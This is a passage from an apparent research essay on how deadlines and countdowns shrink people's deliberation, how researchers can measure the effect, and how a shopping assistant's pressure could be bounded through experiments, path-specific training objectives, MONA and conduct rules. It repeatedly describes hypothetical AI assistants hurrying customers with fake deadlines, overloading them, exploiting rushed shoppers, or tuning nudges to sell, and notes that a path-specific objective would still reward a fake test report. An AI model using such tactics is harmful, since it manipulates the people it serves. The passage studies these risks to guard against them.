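As a control, researchers can measure P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should also be zero. The two added d's cancel the two subtracted ones, so the average stays at zero however few samples people draw. In earlier experiments by Costello, Watts and others, which Zhu and colleagues review in their 2020 paper, this sum did average about zero, while sums with unequal numbers of plus and minus signs reliably didn't. If time pressure shifted both sums, people might be misunderstanding the word "or".

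People might also draw fewer samples for some questions than for others. Zhu and colleagues allow for this because a question with "and" or "or" requires checking two facts about each imagined case. If the shopper draws ten samples for the blade question but only five for the other two, her average gap rises from 8 to 12 points even though nobody has hurried her. Comparing hurried and unhurried answers to the same questions is therefore safer than inferring the number of samples from a single gap.

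Researchers can also learn little about one person from this check. On this model, a single set of three answers has a standard deviation of 21 points with ten samples and 28 with two, both larger than the 17-point difference researchers are looking for. They would need about 35 people in each group to detect it reliably. With the weaker prior that best fitted British texts (a b of 0.27), the gap grows only from 3 to 11 points, and they would need about 300 people per group.

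### Estimating samples from repeated answers

The gap depends on both b and the number of samples. Sundh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* by asking each question several times and measuring how much a person's answers vary.

If a shopper never imagines the blender catching fire, the Bayesian sampler with ten samples and b = 1 predicts that she will put the risk at 8.3% every time, because she adds the same imaginary samples to a count of zero. In Costello and Watts's model, she could give the same average by misreading 8.3% of her samples, but her answers would vary between 0%, 10% and sometimes 20%.

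If m is the average of a person's answers to a question, the Bayesian sampler predicts that their variance will be

variance = m(1 − m) / N − d(1 − d) / N.

Researchers calculate m(1 − m) and the variance for each question and fit a straight line through the points. The slope is 1/N, so a slope of 0.5 means two samples and a slope of 0.1 means ten. The line should start below zero if people adjust their estimates with a prior, and at zero if they only misread samples. If people instead calculated each answer and then added the same amount of random error, the line would be flat and above zero.

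Sundh and colleagues first tested the method on 100 simulated people, whose true number of samples ranged from 1 to 250. The estimates were off by about 7 samples on average, compared with 20 for an earlier method that tended to overestimate. They then applied it to four experiments in which people, mostly students, judged the chances of English weather or of events such as an early general election. The estimates were 2.7, 6.7, 3.1 and 6.4 samples per judgment. In all four experiments the line started below zero, as the Bayesian sampler predicts.

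For two of these experiments, the earlier method estimated medians of 10 and 48 samples from the same answers, so an estimated budget depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. The new method also works better for groups than for individuals. When analysed individually, only 76 of the 323 participants had a line that started significantly below zero, which Sundh and colleagues say is to be expected with so few answers per person. People who round their answers or remember their earlier ones will vary less, and so seem to draw more samples than they do.

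None of the four experiments tested time pressure, but the values fitted to the third suggest how large its effect could be. With those values, going from three samples to one would widen the gap in the coherence check from 8 to 18 points. A test would need a time limit on each question, because each person has to give at least 120 answers, too many for a single two-minute countdown.

### Inferring a budget from actions

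Shoppers rarely state probabilities, but their clicks and choices can be observed. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) estimate how much computation people do before such actions. They assume that a person uses a procedure that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any point. They run this procedure, record the probability it assigns to the person's actual choice after each step, and look for the budgets, measured in steps, that best explain many choices. Because each step builds on the last, testing every budget up to twenty steps takes no more computation than running the procedure once for twenty steps.

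The usual alternative treats mistakes as noise and assumes that the worse an option is, the less often people choose it. Suppose a shopper picks the cheaper of two phone contracts when the website displays the total price, but the more expensive one when she has to add up five separate fees. Each contract's total price is the same in both cases, so a model based only on the contracts' value predicts the same rate of mistakes. A model in which she has a limited budget for thinking predicts more mistakes when she has more fees to add.

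Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three tasks. In the first, five simulated agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze. The method recovered their budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the noise model. But the agents followed the procedure the method assumes, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

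The other two tasks used human data. In one, a game of nearly 47,000 rounds, one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how a listener would interpret the words. The weakest players seemed to describe colours literally, while better ones sometimes thought about the listener. Yet when the researchers grouped players by skill, estimating budgets predicted which colour the speaker meant about as accurately as the noise model did (84.0% against 83.9%). When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it was slightly less accurate (82.7% against 83.5%).

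Chess comes closest to a test of time pressure. Using about 75,000 moves with data on the players and the time they had, Jacob and colleagues found that the estimated budget rose with the time allowed, from games lasting seconds to games lasting hours. It also rose with the strength of the player and of the opponent. The method predicted 44.15% of moves when it grouped games by time allowed, compared with 43.61% for the best existing alternative. We would expect the increase with time if less time means less thinking, but players choose their own format, and those who like very fast games may differ in other ways. The method also measures the budget in positions that a chess program examines, which need not correspond to a player's thoughts.

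Two later studies extend this approach, both with simulated agents. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) estimates how quickly an agent forgets as it searches a maze for a goal it saw earlier. For each of several possible memory limits, the method works out what the agent might still remember, then favours the limits that best predict its next move. It found the right limit from fewer than 100 steps, but it was given the maze and the general way in which the agent forgot. An assistant watching a shopper would not have such precise information about the shopper's surroundings or way of forgetting.

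Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, ask which tasks reveal the most about how far ahead someone plans and how much they remember. No single task was best by every measure they considered, and some tasks leave the behaviour ambiguous. A puzzle that ends after two moves, for instance, can't distinguish someone who plans two moves ahead from someone who plans three. A short purchase with one button may likewise reveal almost nothing about a shopper's cognitive budget, however good the model used to infer it.

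### Different causes, same behaviour

A model may fit a person's answers well but be wrong about what caused them. The four people below each have an average gap of 25 points in the coherence check, but only one draws few samples.

| How the person answers | Average gap | Slope of the variance line | Where the line starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws 2 samples, with b at 1 | 25 points | 0.5 | −0.09 |
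| Draws 10 samples, with a stronger prior (b at 5) | 25 points | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| Draws 10 samples and misreads a quarter of them, with no prior | 25 points | 0.1 | 0 |
| Draws 10 samples, with b at 1, but answers 40% of questions at random | 25 points | −0.5 | 0.17 |

In theory, the two can be told apart by the variance line, which even slopes the wrong way for the person who answers at random. But a little random answering is harder to notice. Someone who draws ten samples and answers one question in twenty at random has a slope of about 0.05, which implies 19 samples. So if distraction makes people occasionally careless, the method could make them appear to be thinking more.

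Fitting a model to a person's behavior cannot show whether she draws two samples because she is hurried or because she doesn't care about the answer. Determining whether somebody else reduced her budget requires comparing her behavior with how she would otherwise have behaved.

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) studies a similar problem in people's perceptual estimates, such as the tilt of a bar. It proves that when all the trials are equally noisy, and the noise is small, different pairs of prior and loss function (how much a person minds errors of different sizes) can predict the same answers. Adding trials with a different amount of noise, for example by showing the bar for longer, usually rules out the wrong pairs. Researchers need to know that the noise changed, but not by how much.

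Their proof doesn't cover mental samples, but varying the time helps there for a related reason. In the Bayesian sampler, N/b equals 1/d − 2, so if the gap grows from 8.3 points to 25, N falls from ten times b to twice b. If b stays the same, the number of samples has fallen to a fifth, whatever b is. Measuring one quantity separately can also help. In simulations, *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) found it hard to tell uncertain senses from an uncertain prior, and the estimates became much more accurate once one of the two was fixed at its true value. Researchers could estimate a person's b without time pressure and use the same value when she is hurried, though hurry might change it.

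### Separating the news of a deadline from the lack of time

The surest way to find out whether a deadline reduces thinking is to assign people to deadlines at random, so that carelessness, strong priors and strong interest in the product are about equally common in every group. But an experiment that only compares a countdown with no countdown couldn't separate the effect of having less time from the effect of learning that the offer is ending.

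Researchers can vary the news that an offer is ending separately from the time people have to decide. Everyone reads the same reviews before the clock starts, so that the hurried groups don't have less evidence. Half of the participants then learn that the offer is about to end. Independently, half get fifteen minutes to decide and half get two. Those who hear that the offer is ending but have fifteen minutes must also hear that the shop will hold the price for them, or they will hurry anyway. Those who have two minutes but hear nothing about a deadline see a prompt for their decision when the time is up.

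If the news again raises the posterior from 30% to 35%, and people draw nine samples in fifteen minutes but only one in two, the voting model predicts these shares of buyers:

| | Fifteen minutes | Two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the offer is ending | 10% | 30% |
| Told that the offer is ending | 17% | 35% |

Having less time raises sales by 18 to 20 points, and the news raises them by 5 to 7. A company that compares its usual page with a countdown sees only that sales rise from 10% to 35%, and can't tell how much of the increase comes from each. White and colleagues used a similar method to separate the two effects for preselected options.

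An effect of time would still not prove that people drew fewer samples. If half of the hurried people clicked at random, purchases of the bad blender would rise from 10% to 30% and purchases of the good one would fall from 90% to 70%, as the voting model predicts for one sample. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations with an obviously bad offer. If the chance that a product is worth buying is only 1%, a person who draws one sample buys it 1% of the time, whereas a group in which half click at random buys it about 25% of the time. A preselected "buy" button would instead raise sales of both blenders.

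### Asking again without pressure

Researchers can also ask everyone the same question a week later with no time limit. If hurry caused the extra purchases, the hurried group's purchase rate should fall from 30% to 10%, while the unhurried group's rate stays at 10%.

A change of mind by one person is much weaker evidence. Someone who decides about the bad blender twice, drawing nine new samples each time, will reverse her decision 18% of the time without being hurried. Among people who were hurried at first and drew one sample, then later drew nine, 34% will reverse theirs. About half of the reversals in the hurried group would therefore have happened anyway, so researchers have to ask both groups again and compare how often they reverse.

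People may also have different evidence a week later. Suppose they have forgotten the complaint about the burning smell and returned to their prior belief that 60% of such blenders last. Then 73% of people taking nine samples would buy, and more time would seem to have made them keener. Showing them the reviews again prevents this. Some will have seen a better price or talked to a friend in the meantime, but this shouldn't create a difference between the groups if it happens equally often in both. That no longer holds once people have really bought the blender, because owners find out whether it works.

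Memory can also hide an effect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent. The hurried group would then stay near 30% even though hurry had misled them. To measure this, researchers could include some people who read the reviews at the start but make their first decision a week later.

### How many people an experiment needs

The number of participants depends mostly on the size of the difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares who buy in two groups, each group needs about

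n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

| Shares who buy | Where such a difference might arise | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | Everyone goes from nine samples to one | 60 |
| 17% and 10% | The news of a deadline changes the evidence | 340 |
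| 30% and 26% | Only one shopper in five would have thought for longer | 2,000 |
| 12% and 10% | Hurry has a slight effect on everyone | 3,800 |

A university can easily recruit 120 people, but an experiment of that size would usually miss the smaller effects. Testing whether news of a deadline changes the effect of having less time takes even more people. In the example above, the test would have to distinguish a difference of 20 points from one of 18, which would take about 10,000 people in each of the four groups. A company with millions of users could run such an experiment in a day, so those who profit from a small effect are often the best placed to detect it.

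### What a company's logs can show

A deployed assistant's logs record what it did, so checking its behavior doesn't require guessing what anyone was thinking. The logs show when it displayed a countdown, whether expired offers came back, and how many claims it put in each reply. They may also show whether countdowns appear mostly after a customer opens the negative reviews.

The effect on customers is harder to detect. A log may record that a customer took ninety seconds to buy, but not whether she spent them reading, comparing prices on another site or doing something unrelated, or whether she had decided the day before. Comparing customers who saw a countdown with those who didn't can be misleading if the assistant chose who saw it. Suppose it shows the countdown only to doubtful customers, and this raises the share of them who buy from 10% to 30%, while 50% of all other customers buy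 without one. The countdown then appears to reduce sales, although it tripled them among the customers who saw it.

Logs are far more useful if the company showed the countdown at random, as in an A/B test. An auditor could then calculate the countdown's total effect on sales, but couldn't separate the effect of learning about the deadline from the effect of having less time. Returns and cancellations can't separate these effects either, since a customer who returns a blender has had a chance to use it.

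A company could learn more by recording pauses, scrolling, corrections and eye movements, or by having the assistant ask customers how likely they think various outcomes are. Answering the questions would take up some of the customers' attention, and the recordings would show the company in detail when each customer is tired, forgetful or distracted. Zhu, Katt and Kaski want assistants to use such estimates to help people, for example by giving a small reminder to someone who needs only that and direct advice to someone who has forgotten more. But a seller could use the same estimates to decide which customers to hurry.

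Researchers can avoid most of this by studying volunteers. If everyone's budget drops from nine samples to one, 120 volunteers are enough to detect the drop without estimating any individual's budget. An auditor working with a company's logs likewise needs only the number of people in each randomly assigned group and how many of them bought.

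## How the effect could be bounded

A regulator could limit how far an assistant's pressure may move people's judgments, or limit what the assistant may do. Akbulut and colleagues draw the same distinction in their tests for manipulation, measuring efficacy (how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour) separately from propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics). In their conversations about policy, the model used such tactics far more often when instructed to manipulate, but changed hardly any more minds. Limiting an assistant's conduct therefore doesn't necessarily limit its effect. Developers could also train the assistant so that it gains nothing by hurrying people.

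### A limit on the effect

A bound should limit how far a person's judgment under her actual budget differs from the judgment she would reach from the same evidence under her reference budget. Because the evidence is held fixed, this difference excludes the effect of anything she learns from hearing about a deadline.

For a choice, this distance is a difference in probability. In the voting model, a shopper with a reference budget of nine samples buys the bad blender 10% of the time, and a countdown that leaves her only one sample raises that chance by 20 points. If a regulator allowed an increase of 5 points, seven samples would be enough, because she would buy 13% of the time, but five would not, because she would buy 16% of the time. The regulator wouldn't need to know how good the blender is, because going from nine samples to seven changes the chance of buying by less than 3 points whatever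 the posterior.

For an estimate, the distance is an amount of money. In the anchoring model, the bias after i steps is at most M · rⁱ, so it is no larger than a tolerance e once

i ≥ ln(M / e) / ln(1/r).

With M at 60, r at 0.8 and a tolerance of $5, the formula gives 11.1, so the shopper needs 12 full steps to bring her average estimate within $5 of the $60 that her evidence supports. Even unhurried, her reference budget of 11.6 steps leaves a bias of about $4.50, for an average estimate of about $64.50. A $5 limit is therefore easier to meet if we measure from that reference. Nine steps bring her average estimate to about $68, which is less than $4 above it.

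Doubling the initial bias adds only about three steps to the 12. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 has a larger effect, doubling the number of steps to 24. Lieder and colleagues convert steps into time by assuming that a person takes a certain number of steps per second after a fixed delay. If we ignore the delay, a shopper who needs 12 steps of five seconds each needs one minute, while a shopper who needs 24 steps of ten seconds each needs four minutes. A two-minute countdown would meet the limit for the first shopper but not the second.

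A limit on the distance from the exact posterior would be far too strict for someone who judges probabilities by counting independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the share of N samples misses the true probability by ε or more with a chance of at most

2 · exp(−2Nε²).

She needs 185 samples to be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. That number is high because the inequality covers every possible probability, but even for the blender's 30% chance of lasting, she would need roughly 80. Sundh and colleagues estimated that people draw between about three and seven samples per judgment, so people with plenty of time would also draw too few.

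### What a proof would need

To prove that a countdown stays within the limit for a particular shopper, we would need to know her M, her r and how many steps she takes per second. The theorem that Lieder and colleagues rely on shows that suitable values of M and r exist, but doesn't give them. They depend on the posterior, the starting point and the adjustments a person considers, so they vary by question and by person. Nobody has measured them for people deciding on a purchase.

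The bound would also depend on the model being right. Röseler and colleagues gave people less time in four experiments and did not detect the stronger anchoring that the model predicts. If people don't adjust from an anchor step by step, 12 steps don't guarantee any limit on the effect.

A randomized experiment can bound the average effect without any of these values. Suppose 1,000 shoppers have two minutes to decide, another 1,000 with the same information have fifteen minutes, and 10% of each group buy. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points. With 100 shoppers per group, it would run from about −8.3 to +8.3.

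A bound on the average effect does not guarantee the same bound for each shopper. If only one shopper in five would have used the extra time, an average effect of 2.6 points could mean 13 points for those shoppers. The result also applies only to the messages tested. A website can show everyone the same countdown, but a chatbot writes new messages for each user, and a model update can change all of them at once.

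### Removing the incentive to hurry people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training a system so that it has no incentive to control "delicate" parts of the world. Something is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm, as with people's preferences and political beliefs. An inference budget seems to qualify too, because it is hard to say how long each user ought to think, and a seller can profit from shortening that time.

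For a shopping assistant rewarded for sales, a message can affect the reward along two paths:

message → her evidence → her choice → reward

message → her budget → her choice → reward

A path-specific objective rewards the assistant only for effects that pass through her evidence. During training, the developers calculate the reward as if her budget were what it would have been after some baseline message, such as a plain answer to her question. The assistant's actual effect on her budget then doesn't change its reward.

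The countdown in the earlier example raises the shopper's posterior for the blender from 30% to 35% but cuts her samples from nine to one. By comparison, a favourable test report raises the posterior to 40% and leaves her with all nine samples.

| Message | Chance that she buys | Chance used to calculate the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 10% | 10% |
| Countdown | 35% | 17% |
| Favourable test report | 27% | 27% |

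An assistant trained on actual sales would choose the countdown, while one trained on the path-specific objective would choose the test report. But the second assistant would get the same reward for a fake test report, because a lie also influences her through her evidence. Developers would need a separate way to keep it truthful.

To calculate the figures in the last column, developers must estimate the budget she would otherwise have had. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy policy, which here might be an assistant that never hurries anyone. If that is too difficult, developers can use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or assume that it stays as it was at the start. The estimate must not depend on what the assistant does, because otherwise the incentive returns. In practice, the choice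 of trustworthy policy largely determines the reference budget.

For a single message, an experiment that varies the news of a deadline separately from the time to decide could provide the numbers needed to bound the effect. For a whole conversation, experiments are not enough. A long answer early on teaches the shopper something that affects her choice directly and may also affect how much thought she gives to later messages. No experiment can show what she would have chosen if the same knowledge had affected her choice but not how much thought she gave to those messages. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation can show this, given further assumptions, but it would have to simulate a person's thinking well. They also acknowledge that real settings rarely have an obvious causal diagram and that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe.

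A path-specific objective removes the incentive to create a situation, but not the incentive to exploit one that already exists. In one simulation, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An agent with an ordinary reward pushes the person into a river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. But if the person has already fallen into the river for another reason, the second agent takes the short path too. Similarly, an assistant that never hurries anyone might still learn which crossed-out price is most likely to persuade a shopper who is rushing to catch a train.

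Path-specific objectives also don't prevent all side effects. In a second simulation, a system recommended articles to users, who became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Training the system with these objectives slowed but didn't stop the change in users' preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their approach is safe only when the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. A user's attention may not be stable in this sense, since a long, well-meant answer can exhaust it.

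*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a system for its current step and for an overseer's approval of that step, but not for what happens later. It includes a proof that such a system has no incentive to control later states, but still has an incentive to control the current state. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to tire a shopper over ten messages in order to sell her a warranty in the eleventh. It could still gain from using a countdown to get an immediate sale, unless the overseer disapproved.

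*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that an objective can lead a system to influence people even if the system isn't trying to. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant, each with a path-specific objective, then keeps the one that sells the most. If that version happens to write tiring messages, the company has selected for overload even though it removed the incentive from training. In the article simulation, Farquhar and colleagues applied their correction to the score that decided which systems to copy. A company would have to do the same with its sales tests.

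### Rules of conduct

Rules about what an assistant may do require no model of the shopper's mind. Four rules would address the methods of pressure described earlier.

| Rule | What a transcript can show | How a seller could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| No deadlines without proof | Whether the assistant mentioned a deadline, but not whether it was real | Make the deadline real, or hint that a product sells quickly |
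| A cap on length and interruptions | The words in each reply and the number of unprompted messages | Pack more claims into each sentence, or link to a long document |
| A minimum interval before the user can commit | The interval, if the messages have timestamps | Start the clock before mentioning the fees, or keep sending messages |
| A right to revise | Whether the assistant mentioned it, but not whether cancelling is easy | Make cancelling tedious, or count on people to forget |

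Only the cap can be checked completely from the text of a conversation. It is also the crudest of the four. A conscientious adviser may need three pages to explain a mortgage, and a seller can use the cap as an excuse to leave out the cancellation fee. Applying the cap only to unrequested text would avoid some of these problems, since a user who wants more detail could ask for it.

An auditor needs the shop's later prices or stock records to verify a deadline. Even a verified deadline can hurry people, and the minimum interval prevents this only if the price stays the same while the user waits. The interval should also begin once the user has seen all the important terms, and the seller should not be able to treat silence as acceptance.

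Unlike a minimum interval, a right to revise has an effect that depends on how many people reconsider. Of 100 shoppers who have time for only one sample each, 30 buy the bad blender, compared with 10 if a rule had made them wait and draw nine. If they can cancel afterwards instead, and one buyer in five reconsiders by drawing nine new samples, about 25 keep the blender.

Cancelling also does nothing for people who turned down a good offer in a hurry. With the good blender, 70 in 100 shoppers buy when hurried, compared with 90 in 100 when they have time to think. If all 70 buyers later reconsider, 63 keep the blender, and the 30 who declined have nothing to cancel. To help them, the seller would have to keep the offer open. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but no similar right to accept an offer they have declined.

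### Whether extra time helps

A minimum interval is useful only if people use the time to think. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a course. After practising, participants made 36 predictions, seeing an AI system's answer before each one. The researchers had told them that the system was 85% accurate, but replaced its correct answer with the wrong one in eight cases. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and couldn't move on until the time was up.

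People rejected the deliberately wrong answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the other answers around 10% of the time regardless of the time limit, so the extra time didn't simply make them disagree more in general. The evidence is thin, because each person saw only two of the deliberately wrong answers at each time limit, and the confidence interval for the effect of time nearly included zero.

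In a larger experiment with 479 people, extra time had a much smaller effect. One group had 25 seconds when the AI system's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. A second group had the same times and also saw whether the confidence was low or high. The figures below are for cases where the system had low confidence and was wrong.

| Group | Time in these cases | Correct predictions |
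|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| 10 or 25 seconds at random | 17.5 seconds on average | 36.2% |
| More time when confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with a confidence label | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

The extra time made almost no difference without the label. No group saw the label without the extra time, so the label alone may have produced the whole effect. Rastogi and colleagues also found that people who got more time only for doubtful cases agreed less often with the system's confident answers, perhaps because the waits had made the system seem unreliable. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

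People who saw no advice had the same 25 seconds but were right far more often in these cases, so wrong advice lowered accuracy much more than extra time raised it. This suggests letting people form their own view before they see the advice.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested that order. In its second experiment, 316 people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give to a sick alien. Some saw an AI system's recommendation along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Half of the participants also saw timers, including one that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant followed.

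| When people saw the recommendation | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers | Time per puzzle without timers | Time per puzzle with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

The timers significantly increased overreliance when people saw the recommendation straight away. Under time pressure, asking people for a first answer reduced overreliance by 15 points but added 14 seconds per puzzle, and it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Hurried people were about 75% accurate with either kind of advice, compared with 51% with none.

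People could keep working past the 60-second timers without a penalty, and both groups had 20 minutes in total. The timers still cut the time people spent on each puzzle by almost half when they saw advice straight away. This supports a rule against unnecessary countdowns, even those with no consequence when they reach zero.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when it is applied. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the recommendation less. If hurried people stay close to their initial view, those who form their own answer first should be harder to influence.

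Removing time pressure may not undo its effect. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people solved puzzles in four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. People who started without timers worked much faster in their second block without timers, which followed a block with timers, than in their first. They may have kept hurrying, or they may just have become better at the puzzles. If the hurrying persists, a shopper who has just spent ten minutes with a pushy assistant may not think normally during a short waiting period afterwards.

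None of these experiments let people cancel a decision days later, so they are only indirect evidence about cooling-off periods. A longer cooling-off period gives habits of this kind more time to fade, but it also gives people more time to forget the evidence and the deadline for cancelling.

### What waiting costs

Rules that impose a delay need an exception for emergencies, when waiting could do far more harm than hurried thinking. An assistant that recognises the signs of a stroke, for example, should tell the user to call an ambulance at once. A dishonest system could abuse the exception by claiming, for instance, that someone is emptying the user's bank account. Requiring proof would help here, because the bank could check whether money is leaving the account. A stroke leaves no time for proof, but a company gains little by sending people to hospital, so the exception could be broader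 for advice from which the system's owner has nothing to gain.

Waiting can also leave people worse off in ordinary decisions. Suppose the shopper is busy for reasons of her own, and each step of thinking takes time worth $4 to her. Her total cost from time and remaining bias is lowest, at about $40, when she takes 5.4 steps. If a rule makes her take 12 steps, her bias falls from $18 to $4, but her total cost rises to $52. A rule that protects people from a seller's deadline can thus harm those with real deadlines, unless they can do something else while they wait or waive the interval. However, sellers will ask people to waive it if doing so takes only one click.

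The benefit of slowing down differs between people too. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues took the participants who had seen both kinds of advice under time pressure and split them in half by how much they relied on wrong advice. On hard puzzles, having to answer first raised the accuracy of the more reliant half from 55% to 70%. The other half were about as accurate either way, and the extra step only slowed them down. People's reliance was fairly stable over the session, so an assistant could adapt to each user, but it would then be estimating which users are easy to mislead.

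### Making a decision easier

An assistant can make each step of thinking take less effort instead of giving people more time. If it halved the cost of a step from $1 to 50 cents, the shopper in the anchoring model could still stop whenever she liked, but she would take 14.7 steps instead of 11.6. Her bias would fall from $4.50 to about $2.20, and the total cost of her thinking and remaining bias would fall from $16 to under $10.

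Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, developed a method for choosing which steps of a decision to make easier. They model a decision as a series of mental operations that each take effort, and assume that a person carries out an operation only if it seems worth the effort. They treat a nudge as a change in how much effort the operations take. Given a fixed total amount of effort to remove, a program looks for the reductions that would leave the person best off after subtracting the effort of deciding.

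To test the method, the researchers recruited 150 people online for a game with six options. Each option was worth one of three amounts, depending on the colour of a ball. Some amounts were hidden, and participants used one point per click to reveal them, with up to four clicks for each amount. In every round, the researchers reduced the points needed to reveal hidden amounts by a total of six, either at random or where their program predicted the greatest benefit.

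With the program's reductions, participants earned an average of 89.66 points per round, compared with 81.55 with random ones. They made better choices, worth 93.14 points instead of 85.54, and lost slightly fewer points to clicks (3.48 instead of 3.99). A waiting period cannot both improve choices and reduce the work of making them.

However, clicks only stand in for thinking. Each click revealed a new fact, so the nudges changed what people knew as well as how much effort they made. The program also had access to all the hidden amounts and the cost of uncovering each one. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that outside the laboratory someone would have to infer the steps of a person's reasoning from her behaviour, though they think even a rough model could produce helpful nudges. They add that people may draw conclusions from a nudge if they can guess its purpose. A later, peer-reviewed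 paper, *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents*, extends the framework to predict how the arrangement of options affects people's choices.

A shopping assistant could use the same idea without any optimisation. It could add up the five fees in a phone contract, put the cancellation charge in the first line instead of on page 41, or show only how two blenders differ. These changes reduce the steps a user needs, so they would help her even if a deadline were real and nobody could extend it.

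But a seller can use the method too. Callaway and colleagues show that the program can maximise the chance that a user picks one option, rather than maximise her overall benefit. It would then make the facts in that option's favour easy to find and leave the others as hard to find as before. Every fact would be true, and the user would face no deadline and might even find the decision pleasantly quick. To tell the two uses apart, an auditor would need to know what the seller had set the program to maximise.
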